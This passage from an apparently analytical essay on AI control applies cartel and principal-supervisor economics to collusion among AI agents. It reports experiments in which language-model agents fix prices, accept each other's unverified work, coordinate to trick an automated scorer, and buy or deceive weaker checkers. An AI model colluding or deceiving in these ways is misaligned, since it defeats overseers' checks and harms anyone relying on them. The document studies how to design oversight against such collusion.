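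Adding a third seller changed the result. In both three-seller markets that mixed the two kinds of agent, prices fell to about the competitive level. By contrast, three full-history agents averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, and four held the price at 0.36. This is some evidence that differences in set-up can hinder collusion in larger groups, but each composition was again run only once.

### Disposition and strength

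Most of these experiments compare agents that behave differently, not agents of clearly unequal ability. Lee's four models were all low-cost ones with minimal reasoning, and a habit of opening at 3.00 instead of 2.50 does not make Gemini a better or worse seller than Claude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used broadly comparable low-cost models, and Bichler and colleagues mostly varied how they deployed a single model. The results are therefore better evidence about differences in behavior than about what a strong model would do with a weak one.

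Bichler and colleagues come closest to testing a large difference in ability when they pair a language model with a simple rule. The rule raises its price by one step after making a sale and lowers it by one step after making none. From the third round on, the language model charged the same price as the rule. Because a tie gave both a sale, the rule kept raising its price and the model kept matching it. They reached the monopoly price in round 21 and stayed there, splitting the profit equally. The rule's reactions made high prices profitable, even though it could not plan ahead or recognize an offer to cooperate.

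Another partner, a learning algorithm, used the language model's price to calculate what each possible price would have earned. It stayed one or two price steps below the language model and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped setting the high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. The results with both partners come from single runs, but they suggest that a partner's reaction to a high price can matter more than its sophistication.

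A language model can also use its advantage to undercut weaker rivals. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model that updated its prices only every 25 rounds with each of four learning algorithms, in ten runs each. The language model earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit, mostly by charging less than rivals that were still learning. Customers kept 72 to 84 percent of the possible gains from trade in these markets, compared with 15 percent when two full-history language models faced each other.

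Stronger reasoning may also affect the division of profit more than the price. When Bichler and colleagues ran a full-history agent and a summary agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra without reasoning, both charged the monopoly price almost all the time and earned equal profits. When both used reasoning, the average price fell only slightly, to 0.34, but the full-history agent earned 96 percent of the profit. Giving reasoning to only one agent would have tested unequal ability more directly.

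A proper test would pair a frontier model with a weak one, then compare them with a pair of frontier models and a pair of weak ones. The experimenter should first have each model find the monopoly price alone, to confirm that they differ in ability. Each model should then face the same scripted rival, to reveal habits such as its opening price and its response to being undercut. Repeating the test with several prompts would also help, because Fish and colleagues found that small changes in wording can affect prices substantially.

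The experimenter could also separate ability from habit by requiring every agent to open at the same price. In Lee's market, for example, Gemini should lose much of its influence if it has to open at 2.50 like Claude. If a frontier model still led or collected more than its partner after opening at the same price, ability would be a more likely cause.

It is hard to predict whether customers would pay more or less in such a market. A frontier model might detect that a weaker one raises its price after every sale, and lead it up to the monopoly price. But it might detect that a leader hardly ever retaliates, and cut its own price to 1.50 in a situation where the DeepSeek sellers kept theirs at 1.79.

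## When the third party is an overseer who sets the rewards

Customers who face colluding sellers can usually only pay the high price or go without. But an overseer sets the agents' rewards, so it can change what an agent earns by colluding, by deviating and after collusion ends. It can also treat one agent differently from another.

### The price of silence

Most economic research on collusion against an overseer builds on a model that Tirole published in 1986. In the model, a principal hires an agent to do some work and a supervisor to report on it. The principal lacks the time or expertise to judge the work directly, so the agent may pay the supervisor to hide its findings.

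*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applies the model to regulation. Congress is the principal, a monopoly firm is the agent and a regulatory agency is the supervisor. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. If Congress does not know, a firm with cheap technology can claim its technology is expensive and collect money for effort it does not make. The agency sometimes finds proof of which technology the firm has, and it can hide that proof but cannot forge it.

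Let S be what the firm gains if the agency hides the proof. The firm loses something in paying for silence, because a bribe carries legal risk and a favor such as a future job may be worth less to the recipient than it costs the giver. If each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, the firm can offer at most S/(1 + λ). Congress therefore prevents silence by paying the agency a reward R for reporting, where

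**R ≥ S/(1 + λ).**

If silence is worth 10 to the firm, Congress has to pay a reward of 5 when half of any payment is lost on the way (λ = 1), and 10 when nothing is lost.

In the model, Congress can also reduce S by giving a firm that appears to have expensive technology weaker incentives to cut costs. A firm with cheap technology then gains less by pretending its technology is expensive. Nobody ends up paying a bribe, but the possibility of bribes still makes production less efficient and raises the price.

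Setting parties with different interests against each other does not necessarily help. Laffont and Tirole add residents who suffer from the firm's pollution and can also pay the agency. The firm wants to hide from Congress any proof that its technology is cheap. The residents want to hide any proof that it is expensive, because Congress would order less output without it. The firm's profit rises as the residents become more influential, at least if Congress cannot shut the firm down.

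The supervisor might also agree not to look for evidence at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

### Two agents that check each other

When two AI agents review each other's work, each is both a worker and a supervisor. Each can stay silent in exchange for the other's silence, so neither needs to offer money.

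As an illustration, suppose each agent makes one fault per period that only the other can see. An agent gains g if its own fault stays hidden, and the overseer pays it r for reporting its partner's. If both stay silent, each earns g. An agent that reports while its partner is still silent earns g + r. Once both report, each earns r. Putting these payoffs into the condition for collusion gives a critical discount factor of

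**(g + r − g)/(g + r − r) = r/g.**

With g = 10 and r = 5 for both agents, silence lasts if their discount factors are at least 0.5. If r is larger than g, silence cannot last however patient they are. If r is negative, silence requires no patience. In effect, r was negative for the agents in *PROVE* that earned more by accepting each other's work.

Now suppose one agent needs less cover (g = 4) and the other needs more (g = 16), so the average is still 10. The second agent will stay silent if its discount factor is at least 5/16, or about 0.31. The first earns 4 a period from mutual silence and 5 from mutual reporting, so it will stay silent only if its partner compensates it. Since the average has not changed, mutual silence fails because of the inequality.

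A gap in capability could easily produce such a pair. The stronger agent probably makes fewer faults, and its weaker partner may miss some of them, so it gains less from the partner's silence. It also finds more faults in the partner's work and can collect more rewards for reporting them. Both make it more willing to report. The weaker agent, which has more faults to hide and finds fewer to report, would want to pay for the stronger agent's silence.

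### Unequal rewards for equal agents

The overseer can create inequality on purpose. Suppose both agents have g = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, and the overseer can spend 10 a period on rewards. If it offers 5 to each, the critical discount factor is 0.5 and both stay silent. If it offers 9.5 to one agent and 0.5 to the other, the favored agent's critical discount factor is 0.95, which is above 0.9, so it reports. Once the silence has ended, the small reward gives the other agent a reason to report too. To end the silence with equal rewards, the overseer would have to offer each agent more than 9, which would cost almost twice as much.

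An overseer who offers unequal rewards should offer the larger one to the agent with less to hide, but may not know which agent that is. The agents with g = 4 and g = 16, for example, cannot sustain silence with equal rewards of 5. If the overseer instead offers 0.5 to the first and 9.5 to the second, who has more to hide, they can sustain silence with discount factors of only 0.13 and 0.59.

*Collusion and discrimination in organizations* (Ishiguro, 2004) derives a similar policy for workers whose pay depends on how they perform relative to each other. It shows that the best contract that prevents them from colluding pays them differently even if they are equally able. Workers can defeat relative pay by slacking off together. Suppose two workers compete for a prize of 10, and effort costs 2 and raises a worker's chance of doing well from 40 to 80 percent. If both work, each wins half the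 time and earns 3 on average after the cost of effort. A worker who slacks off alone wins only 30 percent of the time and still earns 3 on average, so there is no gain. But if both slack off and agree to split the prize evenly, each gets 5.

The policy has limits. According to *Divide and Conquer* (Chen 2005), Ishiguro's contracts can get the favored worker to make an effort, but they can't get both workers to do so. Unequal pay is also not always useful. In *Collusion and Outcome Equivalency* (Shin 2008), where the agents have private information, the principal does just as well with only limited power to pay them differently.

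### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities also treat firms unequally, but they do not choose the favored firm in advance. A leniency program spares the first cartel member that confesses and punishes the rest. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the US version, which guarantees amnesty from criminal prosecution to the first firm that confesses. In the European truck cartel, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel, while the European Commission fined other members a total of 2.93 billion euros.

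The same rule works for the two checkers. Suppose the overseer offers the whole 10 to whichever agent reports first in a period, and each is equally likely to be first if both report. With g = 10, an agent earns 10 from silence, 20 if it alone reports, and 5 on average once both report. The critical discount factor is (20 − 10)/(20 − 5) = 0.67, which is higher than the 0.5 under equal rewards but lower than the 0.95 when the overseer names a favorite. Agents with a discount factor of 0.9 could therefore still sustain silence under this rule, but the overseer can use it without knowing anything about the agents.

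Idowu and colleagues also describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing algorithms, which collude without an agreement that a seller could confess to. Under this rule, a platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, in case the others retaliate. This raises N, the deviator's payoff under punishment. If the guarantee kept N at the collusive profit, no discount factor below 1 could sustain collusion. In theory, the platform would never have to pay, because every seller would try to cut its price first.

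### How colluders can answer

The partner that gains more from silence can pay the other to keep quiet, just as a low-cost seller can pay its rival to stay idle. Suppose agent 2 gives agent 1 a payment worth T at the end of every period in which both stayed silent, and this costs agent 2 (1 + λ)T. Agent 1 stays silent if r₁ − T ≤ δg₁, and agent 2 if r₂ + (1 + λ)T ≤ δg₂. A payment that satisfies both exists if

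**δ ≥ ((1 + λ)r₁ + r₂)/((1 + λ)g₁ + g₂).**

If side payments arrive in full, the threshold is total rewards divided by total gains from cover. For the agents with g = 4 and g = 16, that is 10/20 = 0.5, the same as for two equal agents, so the side payment removes the whole effect of inequality on the threshold. At that discount factor, a payment of 3 is enough and leaves them with 7 and 13 a period, compared with 5 each if they report.

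The table gives the critical discount factor for different pairs and reward schemes. The overseer never pays out more than 10 a period.

| Gains from cover | Rewards for reporting | No payments | Costless payments | Half of each payment lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 10 | 9.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 to the first to report | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
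| 4 and 16 | 5 and 5 | impossible | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 and 16 | 9.5 and 0.5 | impossible | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 4 and 16 | 0.5 and 9.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 4 and 16 | 10 to the first to report | impossible | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Favoring one agent works well if the agents cannot pay each other, but achieves nothing if they can pay each other without loss. Rewarding the first agent to report works better when such payments are possible. Each agent is tempted by the full 10, so their combined temptation is 20, although the overseer pays only one of them. This rule would therefore be safer for an overseer that cannot tell whether its agents exchange favors. The overseer can also make payments between agents lose more of their value, for instance by stopping them from transferring compute or money to each other.

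Colluders can also demand collateral from each member and confiscate it if that member reports. In the pair with g = 10 and rewards of 9.5 and 0.5, collateral of 5 would keep the favored agent silent at a discount factor of 0.9. Collateral would not work on the agent with g = 4 and a reward of 5, because it earns less from silence than from reporting and so has no reason to join.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, try to defeat collateral by keeping the reporter anonymous. In their system for robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world, each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and an agent that reports a collusive group receives the other members' deposits. A cryptographic signature proves that one of the agents sent the report without revealing which. Liu and colleagues calculate that among ten agents, an adversary has only a 10 percent chance of guessing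 the reporter. But colluders know who else was in their group, so in a group of three, each betrayed member has only two suspects. In a pair, the betrayed agent knows that its partner reported it unless someone else could have found out.

Generous pay can help agents enforce collusion. *Cooperation or Collusion?* (Ishihara and Muramoto, 2019) studies agents who monitor one another over a long relationship. Paying them more than they need to stay gives them more to lose if the relationship breaks down, which makes their threats against each other more effective. They may use those threats to make each other work or collude.

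### When the colluders hide things from each other

To arrange a side payment, the agents must agree on how much each needs. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, observe that earlier theorists had assumed either that agents could not enforce their agreements or that the principal could prevent them at no cost. In their model, agents can communicate and collude, but each has private information that its partner lacks.

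In the example of the two checkers, agent 2 has g = 16 but does not know whether its partner has g = 4 or g = 16. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, and the rewards are 5 each. A partner with g = 4 needs a payment of 1.4 to stay silent. A partner with g = 16 would stay silent without one, but it will ask for the same payment. If agent 2 can make only one offer, it can pay 1.4 and keep 14.6 for certain, or it can refuse and earn 16 if its partner has g = 16 and 5 if its partner has g = 4. It does better to refuse if it thinks there is less than about a 13 percent chance that the partner has g = 4. When it refuses and the partner does have g = 4, the partner does not stay silent, although both agents would have gained from paid silence.

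Chen argues that an overseer can create this problem deliberately by picking a favorite at random and telling only one of the agents which of them it picked. The informed agent then has a reason to claim a larger share of the gains from colluding, whether or not it is the favorite. The agents can no longer divide those gains without loss, and in Chen's model this lets the overseer get both of them to work.

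Suppose the overseer draws lots between two checkers with g = 10, gives one a reward of 9.5 and the other 0.5, and tells only agent 1 the result. If agent 1 is the favorite, it needs a payment of at least 9.5 − 10δ to stay silent. If it is not, it will claim to be, so agent 2 has to pay in both cases. Agent 2 expects a reward of 5 for reporting, so it stays silent only if 5 + (9.5 − 10δ) ≤ 10δ, or δ ≥ 0.725. If both agents had known the result, costless payments would have lowered the threshold to 0.5. If neither had known, it would have been 0.5 even without payments. Unequal rewards can therefore deter collusion between agents that can pay each other when only one of them knows who is favored.

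Preventing collusion can still reduce efficiency. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies agents whose private information is correlated, as it would be for two AI agents that have each learned how hard a task is. The principal can obtain a fully efficient outcome if the agents do not collude, but when they can, the best arrangement that collusion cannot defeat is less efficient.

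### Whether AI agents respond to rewards

All these schemes assume that an agent reports when it gains by doing so. Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten language-model agents that competed for tasks worth 100 each. Between two and five of them could collude by monopolizing tasks or physically blocking the others. With no deposit, agents always colluded, whichever model they ran on. With the models' randomness set to zero, agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding once the deposit reached 1,000, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000.

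The agents responded to financial incentives, but not always as the theory assumes. When the experimenters removed the reward for reporting and kept the penalty, DeepSeek agents' collusion rate rose again at deposits above 3,000, reaching 53 percent at 4,000, even though a larger penalty should not have encouraged them. Removing anonymity at a deposit of 1,000 raised their collusion rate from 63 to 85 percent, which fits the idea that they feared retaliation.

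The gap between the two models suggests that an overseer might also use inequality by including one agent that responds strongly to rewards in each team, since a single member can expose the group. That agent might not report after talking to its less responsive partners, because they could offer it something it values more.

The theory also makes assumptions about agents that may not hold. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned to collude without any internal representation of doing so, and such an agent has nothing to confess. Other agents may not care about future punishment if their operators can easily copy or reset them. A reset that erased the checkers' memory of who reported whom would also prevent them from retaliating, which would make it harder for them to keep each other silent. The reward for reporting, like a side payment, also has to be something the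 agent values.

### Whether the overseer can verify a report

Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it, but an AI agent can falsely claim that its partner made an error or joined a conspiracy. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may file false reports against competitors, and that an overseer may find it hard to check evidence made up of summaries or internal representations.

A penalty for rejected reports helps deter false ones, but larger rewards require more accurate checking. Suppose the overseer deducts 5 for each rejected report. With a reward of 5, a false report is worth making only if the overseer accepts more than half of all false reports. With a reward of 9.5, it is worth making if the overseer accepts more than 34 percent. The penalty can also deter honest reports. If the overseer mistakenly rejects one true report in ten, the agent with a reward of 0.5 expects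 to gain 0.45 and lose 0.5 by reporting, so it stops.

Agents could also exploit the rewards together by taking turns misbehaving and reporting each other. In the checking example, they gain from this if the reward for a report is larger than the reported agent's loss. If an agent with g = 4 deliberately makes an extra fault and its partner collects 9.5 for reporting it, the pair gains 5.5. Liu and colleagues prevent this by funding the reward from the accused agent's deposit, so members of a group cannot profit by reporting each other.

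In Liu and colleagues' system, an agent must report a plan before the group carries it out. The overseer watches whether the accused agents act as the report predicted, and the reporter loses its deposit if they do not. In runs with one true report and two false ones, the overseer accepted exactly one, so the simulation did not test how the overseer handles ambiguous evidence. The colluders could abandon the plan once they suspect a report, which would make a true accusation look false. Liu and colleagues reply that members who withdraw would forfeit their collateral to the reporter, but this protects the reporter only if the colluders had demanded collateral from one another.

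## Does inequality stop AI systems from colluding against people?

An overseer could break up collusion by paying agents to report each other, or prevent it by choosing agents so different from one another that they never agree to collude. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that such differences could prevent collusion even among superintelligent AI systems, which would be far more capable than people. Experiments with language models can test only parts of this argument, but several from 2026 are directly relevant to its premises.

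### The argument from diversity

People might want superintelligent systems to answer hard questions, including questions about AI safety, but they could not easily tell whether an answer was deceptive. They could ask other superintelligent systems to check it. A common objection is that the systems would all collude and approve each other's deceptions. Drexler's reply has four steps:

1. Collusion fails if a participant it cannot do without refuses. An overseer can show each answer to several critics, any one of which could expose a deception.
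2. AI systems can differ in capability, knowledge, role and aims. An overseer can train some to propose answers and others to find faults, and give each only the information its task requires.
3. These differences make a collusive agreement harder to reach and to keep.
4. A varied set of systems can therefore check one another, even if none of them is trustworthy alone.

Drexler also recommends using many systems, restricting communication between them, and having them make one-off decisions without remembering earlier ones. Drexler repeats the argument in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, and adds that people should choose between plans, while competing AI systems propose, criticize, carry out and monitor them.

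Cartel theory supports several of these recommendations, since agents cannot sustain collusion by threatening punishment if they decide only once or cannot observe each other. But these two restrictions would also hinder collusion between identical agents. A varied set of systems might resist collusion mainly because its members have no memory, in which case the variety would add little.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute his argument, but an overseer still has to know which arrangements work.

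### Agreement by reading code

In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the argument. He expects schemes that set AI systems against each other to stop working once the systems can reason about each other's code, or about what that code probably contains.

In Yudkowsky's example, one superintelligence designs tiny machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any agent that checks and approves its designs. It does not need to know what the checker wants. If the checker can verify the commitment, it approves a dangerous design.

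Yudkowsky's example challenges the claim that differences make agreements fragile. The commitment replaces both the side payment and the threat of punishment, so the agents can collude even if they meet only once. Different aims do not prevent the deal, because each agent gets more of what it wants. Only exactly opposed aims would leave them nothing to trade. An overseer can set the agents' rewards against each other, for instance by paying the designer 10 if a design passes and the checker 10 if it finds a fault. That would not help in Yudkowsky's example, because both agents care much more about something other than their rewards.

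The reply does not cover a strong system paired with a weak one. Yudkowsky says that the checker must be able to verify the commitment, and that human-level intelligences cannot. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* defends a similar view, arguing that better reasoners think more alike, which helps them predict each other. This argument also requires both systems to be strong.

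Suppose the overseer pays a weak checker 5 for reporting a fault, and a strong designer promises it 10 later for staying silent. A checker that cares only about the expected payment stays silent if it thinks the designer is at least 50 percent likely to pay. If the designer promises 1,000 instead, a 0.5 percent likelihood is enough. But a designer that never intends to pay can promise 1,000 as easily as 10, so the checker has good reason to trust the larger promise less.

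The designer could instead pay in advance. Then the checker does not have to trust the designer, and the designer only has to predict whether the checker will return the favor, which a much stronger agent may be good at. However, the checker gains by taking the money and reporting anyway, so this works only if it has a habit of returning favors.

Being easy to predict can also make the weaker agent refuse a deal. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyzes games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In one example, two players would profit from collaborating, but the first could steal the second's money by guessing a password. The players collaborate if simulation is expensive, since the first does not try to guess. But if simulation is cheap, the first player would use it to find the password, so the second refuses to collaborate and both are worse off. In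 other games, cheap simulation can benefit both players.

A weak agent can still collude by ordinary means if it meets its partner repeatedly. For example, the simple pricing rule that reached the monopoly price with a language model could not reason about its partner. Yudkowsky's reply therefore does not settle whether a weak partner would collude, and the evidence on that comes from experiments.

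### Refusals and willing partners

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would agree to collude in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about the cards they put down and can challenge each other's claims. In Cleanup, they compete for apples but have to keep a shared river clean for the apples to grow. The experimenters offered one player a secret tool, either a private channel or strategic hints, and told it that the tool was unfair to the others. A player that accepted had to pick a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. Neither faced a penalty for refusing.

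Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. The experimenters accessed four models through their providers. The table shows how often these four accepted an offer and how often accepting led to an alliance.

| Model offered the tool | Accepted channel | Channel alliances formed | Accepted hints | Hint alliances formed |
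|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always picked Claude as their partner for the hints, and Claude refused. Gemini picked GPT-4.1 and almost always formed an alliance with it. A single refusal stopped collusion, as Drexler's argument requires, but only because each player could ask one partner. If GPT-4.1 had been able to ask again, it would probably have found a willing partner.

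The results also show how much variety an overseer needs among its critics. Suppose it picks five critics at random from the twelve models, and a deception succeeds only if all five go along with it. If the critics responded as these models did to the offer of a channel, at least one would refuse 68 percent of the time. Five copies of one model would offer much less protection, because most models either always accepted or always refused. Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that they will decide differently either, since ten of the twelve gave practically the same answer.

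Refusal also depended on the wording. When the offer described the channel without mentioning unfairness, Claude accepted it every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58 percent of the time. The other ten models always accepted. With this neutral wording, the chance that at least one of five random critics would refuse falls to about 18 percent. Claude and Qwen2.5-72B accepted harmless tools with the same kind of neutral description at most 37 percent of the time, so they were not accepting everything they were offered. A colluding agent has no reason to call its own proposal unfair, so 18 percent is probably the more realistic figure.

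Weaker models were at least as easy to recruit as stronger ones. When the offer included ethical concerns about using the tool, the acceptance rate of every larger model fell to 16 percent or less, but three of the four smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, still accepted 55 to 100 percent of the time. An overseer who pairs a strong agent with a weak one may therefore give the strong agent a more willing partner.

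In both games, two players could collude without the consent of the other two, just as members of a partial cartel can collude without that of the producers outside it. Zeng and Rudzicz studied actual play only with the smallest models. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged 31 percent of claims, down from 98 percent, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game.

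Having many agents does not guarantee that collusion requires everyone's consent either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate environments, in which agents coordinated for days to trick an automated scorer. One agent considered the activity malicious and decided not to take part, but the others did not need its participation.

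### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Differences between agents might still make collusion easy to break once it has started. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this in a game much like the one in *PROVE*. The logs were again too long for the message channel, so the rule required both agents to reject each other's work, but accepting it usually earned more reward.

For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories from pairs of agents running that model, each at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time. Cahyono then resumed each history several times with one thing changed, usually for five more rounds. The first four rows of the table give the share of rounds in which both agents accepted. The last two give the share of verdicts in which each agent accepted after a new agent replaced its partner.

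| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Partner replaced, no reward: remaining agent | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Partner replaced, no reward: newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

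Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behavior but was not needed to sustain it. Once the reward stops, the agents gain nothing from the behavior, so it does not strictly meet the definition of collusion used here. It is closer to a shared habit, though it can do the same harm to anyone who relies on the checks.

When there was no reward, the newcomer's refusals prevented mutual acceptance in every run. This supports the claim that one unwilling participant is enough to stop an arrangement that needs both. But the other agent still accepted work it had not verified.

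If the reward continued, the newcomer usually learned to accept too. The next table shows how often both agents accepted at least twice within five rounds of the replacement.

| Remaining agent | GPT newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 47% | 100% | 87% |

When the newcomer came from a different model, collusion re-formed in 69 of 90 runs, or 77 percent, compared with an average of 79 percent when it came from the same model. Each model fills each role equally often in both averages, so the comparison separates the effect of mixing models from the models' own tendencies, and mixing made almost no difference. Which model joined did matter, because DeepSeek agents started accepting much sooner than the others. Collusion was also more likely when one agent in the pair had already colluded. When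 both agents were new and came from different models, it formed in only 38 of 90 runs, or 42 percent.

Collusion was easy in this game because the agents had no temptation to deviate, which inequality could otherwise have strengthened. Cahyono also used only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, which may overstate how long collusion lasts. The three models differ in kind, but there is no evidence that one was much better at the task.

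Drexler's advice about memory worked better than the advice about variety. Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every history. Even with the reward, no newcomer accepted in its first round, so agents that started afresh each time would probably have followed the rule. Deleting only part of the memory was much less reliable. Deleting past messages stopped GPT-6-Luna agents from colluding, but at least some collusion continued in the eight other combinations of model and deleted material.

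Cahyono also allowed complete logs through the channel, which made it possible to follow the rule, and then planted faulty work. The colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they were evidently still able and willing to check.

### Persuasion, networks and powerful roles

Agents that cannot persuade every other agent to join them may be able to mislead the rest. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language models that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as assigning software jobs. The agents discussed their plans, and then each chose an action. In some runs, the researchers told a few agents to pursue a secret goal together. The researchers measured the colluders' success by regret, which is how far an agent's reward fell short of the best it could have earned given the others' actions.

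They tested three ways of persuading the other agents in the software task: presenting a bad choice as helpful, claiming authority, and offering a favor in return. At least one of these reduced the colluders' regret for every combination of model and communication network except one. Presenting a bad choice as helpful worked most consistently. Claiming authority and offering favors sometimes backfired, raising regret to as much as 2.65 and 2.77 times its previous level, respectively. In those cases, the colluders had all tried to take the same attractive job and got in each other's way.

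The network therefore affected which tactic worked. In a separate scheduling task, several agents falsely claimed that another agent was unavailable. In most networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. The team's overall performance suffered less, so successful deception did not always do much damage.

An agent's role could matter more than how persuasive it is. In a simulated hospital system, one agent controlled supplies that several departments shared. Groups that included this agent had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08 when they tried to benefit themselves. Groups of departments without it had a regret of 0.20 to 0.32 when they tried to benefit themselves without harming the overall result. These departments had fewer useful actions available. When only one agent controls the supplies, it can protect the hospital by refusing to collude, but even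 a small group is dangerous if that agent joins.

These results do not establish how a gap in ability affects collusion. Nakamura and colleagues compared tactics rather than agents that differed in persuasiveness, and most of their teams ran on a single model. They also gave pairs of agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. The pair's advantage over the other agents increased for 11 of 19 models, but about half would show an increase if the channel had no effect. When the experimenters told the pair to maximize its own reward, its advantage increased for 15 models.

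### Needing, deceiving or bypassing the weaker agent

Inequality protects people best when a strong agent needs a weak one's agreement. For example, a programming agent may be unable to release its code until a weaker reviewer approves it. If the reviewer recognizes a fault, the stronger agent has to offer it something, and the reviewer may distrust the offer or prefer a reward for reporting. The reviewer can refuse, although the experiments with small models give reason to doubt that it will.

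If the stronger agent can deceive the reviewer, it does not need the reviewer's agreement. The two are then not colluding, because the reviewer is a victim of the deception and gains nothing, but the harm to whoever uses the code is the same as if they were.

Suppose a strong agent gains 20 if its faulty work passes, loses 10 if the checker reports it, and gains 0 from honest work. The checker misses a share m of faults. When it finds one, it will stay silent for a payment of 10. Faulty work then always passes, because the checker either misses the fault or takes the payment.

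Now suppose the overseer makes collusion impossible, for example by offering the checker more for a report than the strong agent can afford to pay for silence. Submitting faulty work is then worth 20m − 10(1 − m), or

**30m − 10.**

The strong agent still does it if the checker misses more than a third of faults.

| Faults the checker misses | Faulty work that passes through collusion, if possible | Value of submitting faulty work without collusion | Faulty work that passes without collusion |
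|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −7 | none submitted |
| 30% | 70% | −1 | none submitted |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 17 | 90% |

As the checker gets weaker, collusion becomes rarer, but only because the strong agent needs it less. When the agents can collude, all the faulty work passes in every row of the table. Preventing collusion completely solves the problem if the checker misses 30 percent of faults, but hardly helps if it misses 90 percent. An overseer who measured only how often agents colluded would wrongly conclude that the most unequal pair was the safest.

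Several weak checkers can make up for this if they miss different faults. If each independently misses 90 percent of faults and none can be paid to stay silent, the strong agent stops submitting faulty work once there are eleven checkers, which together miss about 31 percent (0.9¹¹). This is a good argument for Drexler's varied critics, although here variety helps them find more faults rather than stopping them from agreeing.

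However, weak checkers may all miss the same faults. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes a concern that strong models will behave well where weaker supervisors can judge them and badly elsewhere. It also cites an analysis in which chains of weaker overseers succeeded less than 52 percent of the time against systems rated 400 Elo points above the starting overseer. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91 percent of the available points.

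Finally, a strong agent may not need the weak one. It may control enough resources to act alone, which is not collusion, or it may find enough other partners to collude with. For example, if five checkers decide by majority, three that collude can approve anything. In either case, the weak agent's honesty helps only if it notices what is happening and can alert someone able to intervene.

The overseer can make the weak agent necessary again by giving every checker a veto, so that the three colluders also need the other two. But vetoes also block more sound work. If each checker independently rejects 5 percent of sound work by mistake, a majority vote blocks about 0.1 percent of it, while giving all five checkers a veto blocks about 23 percent.
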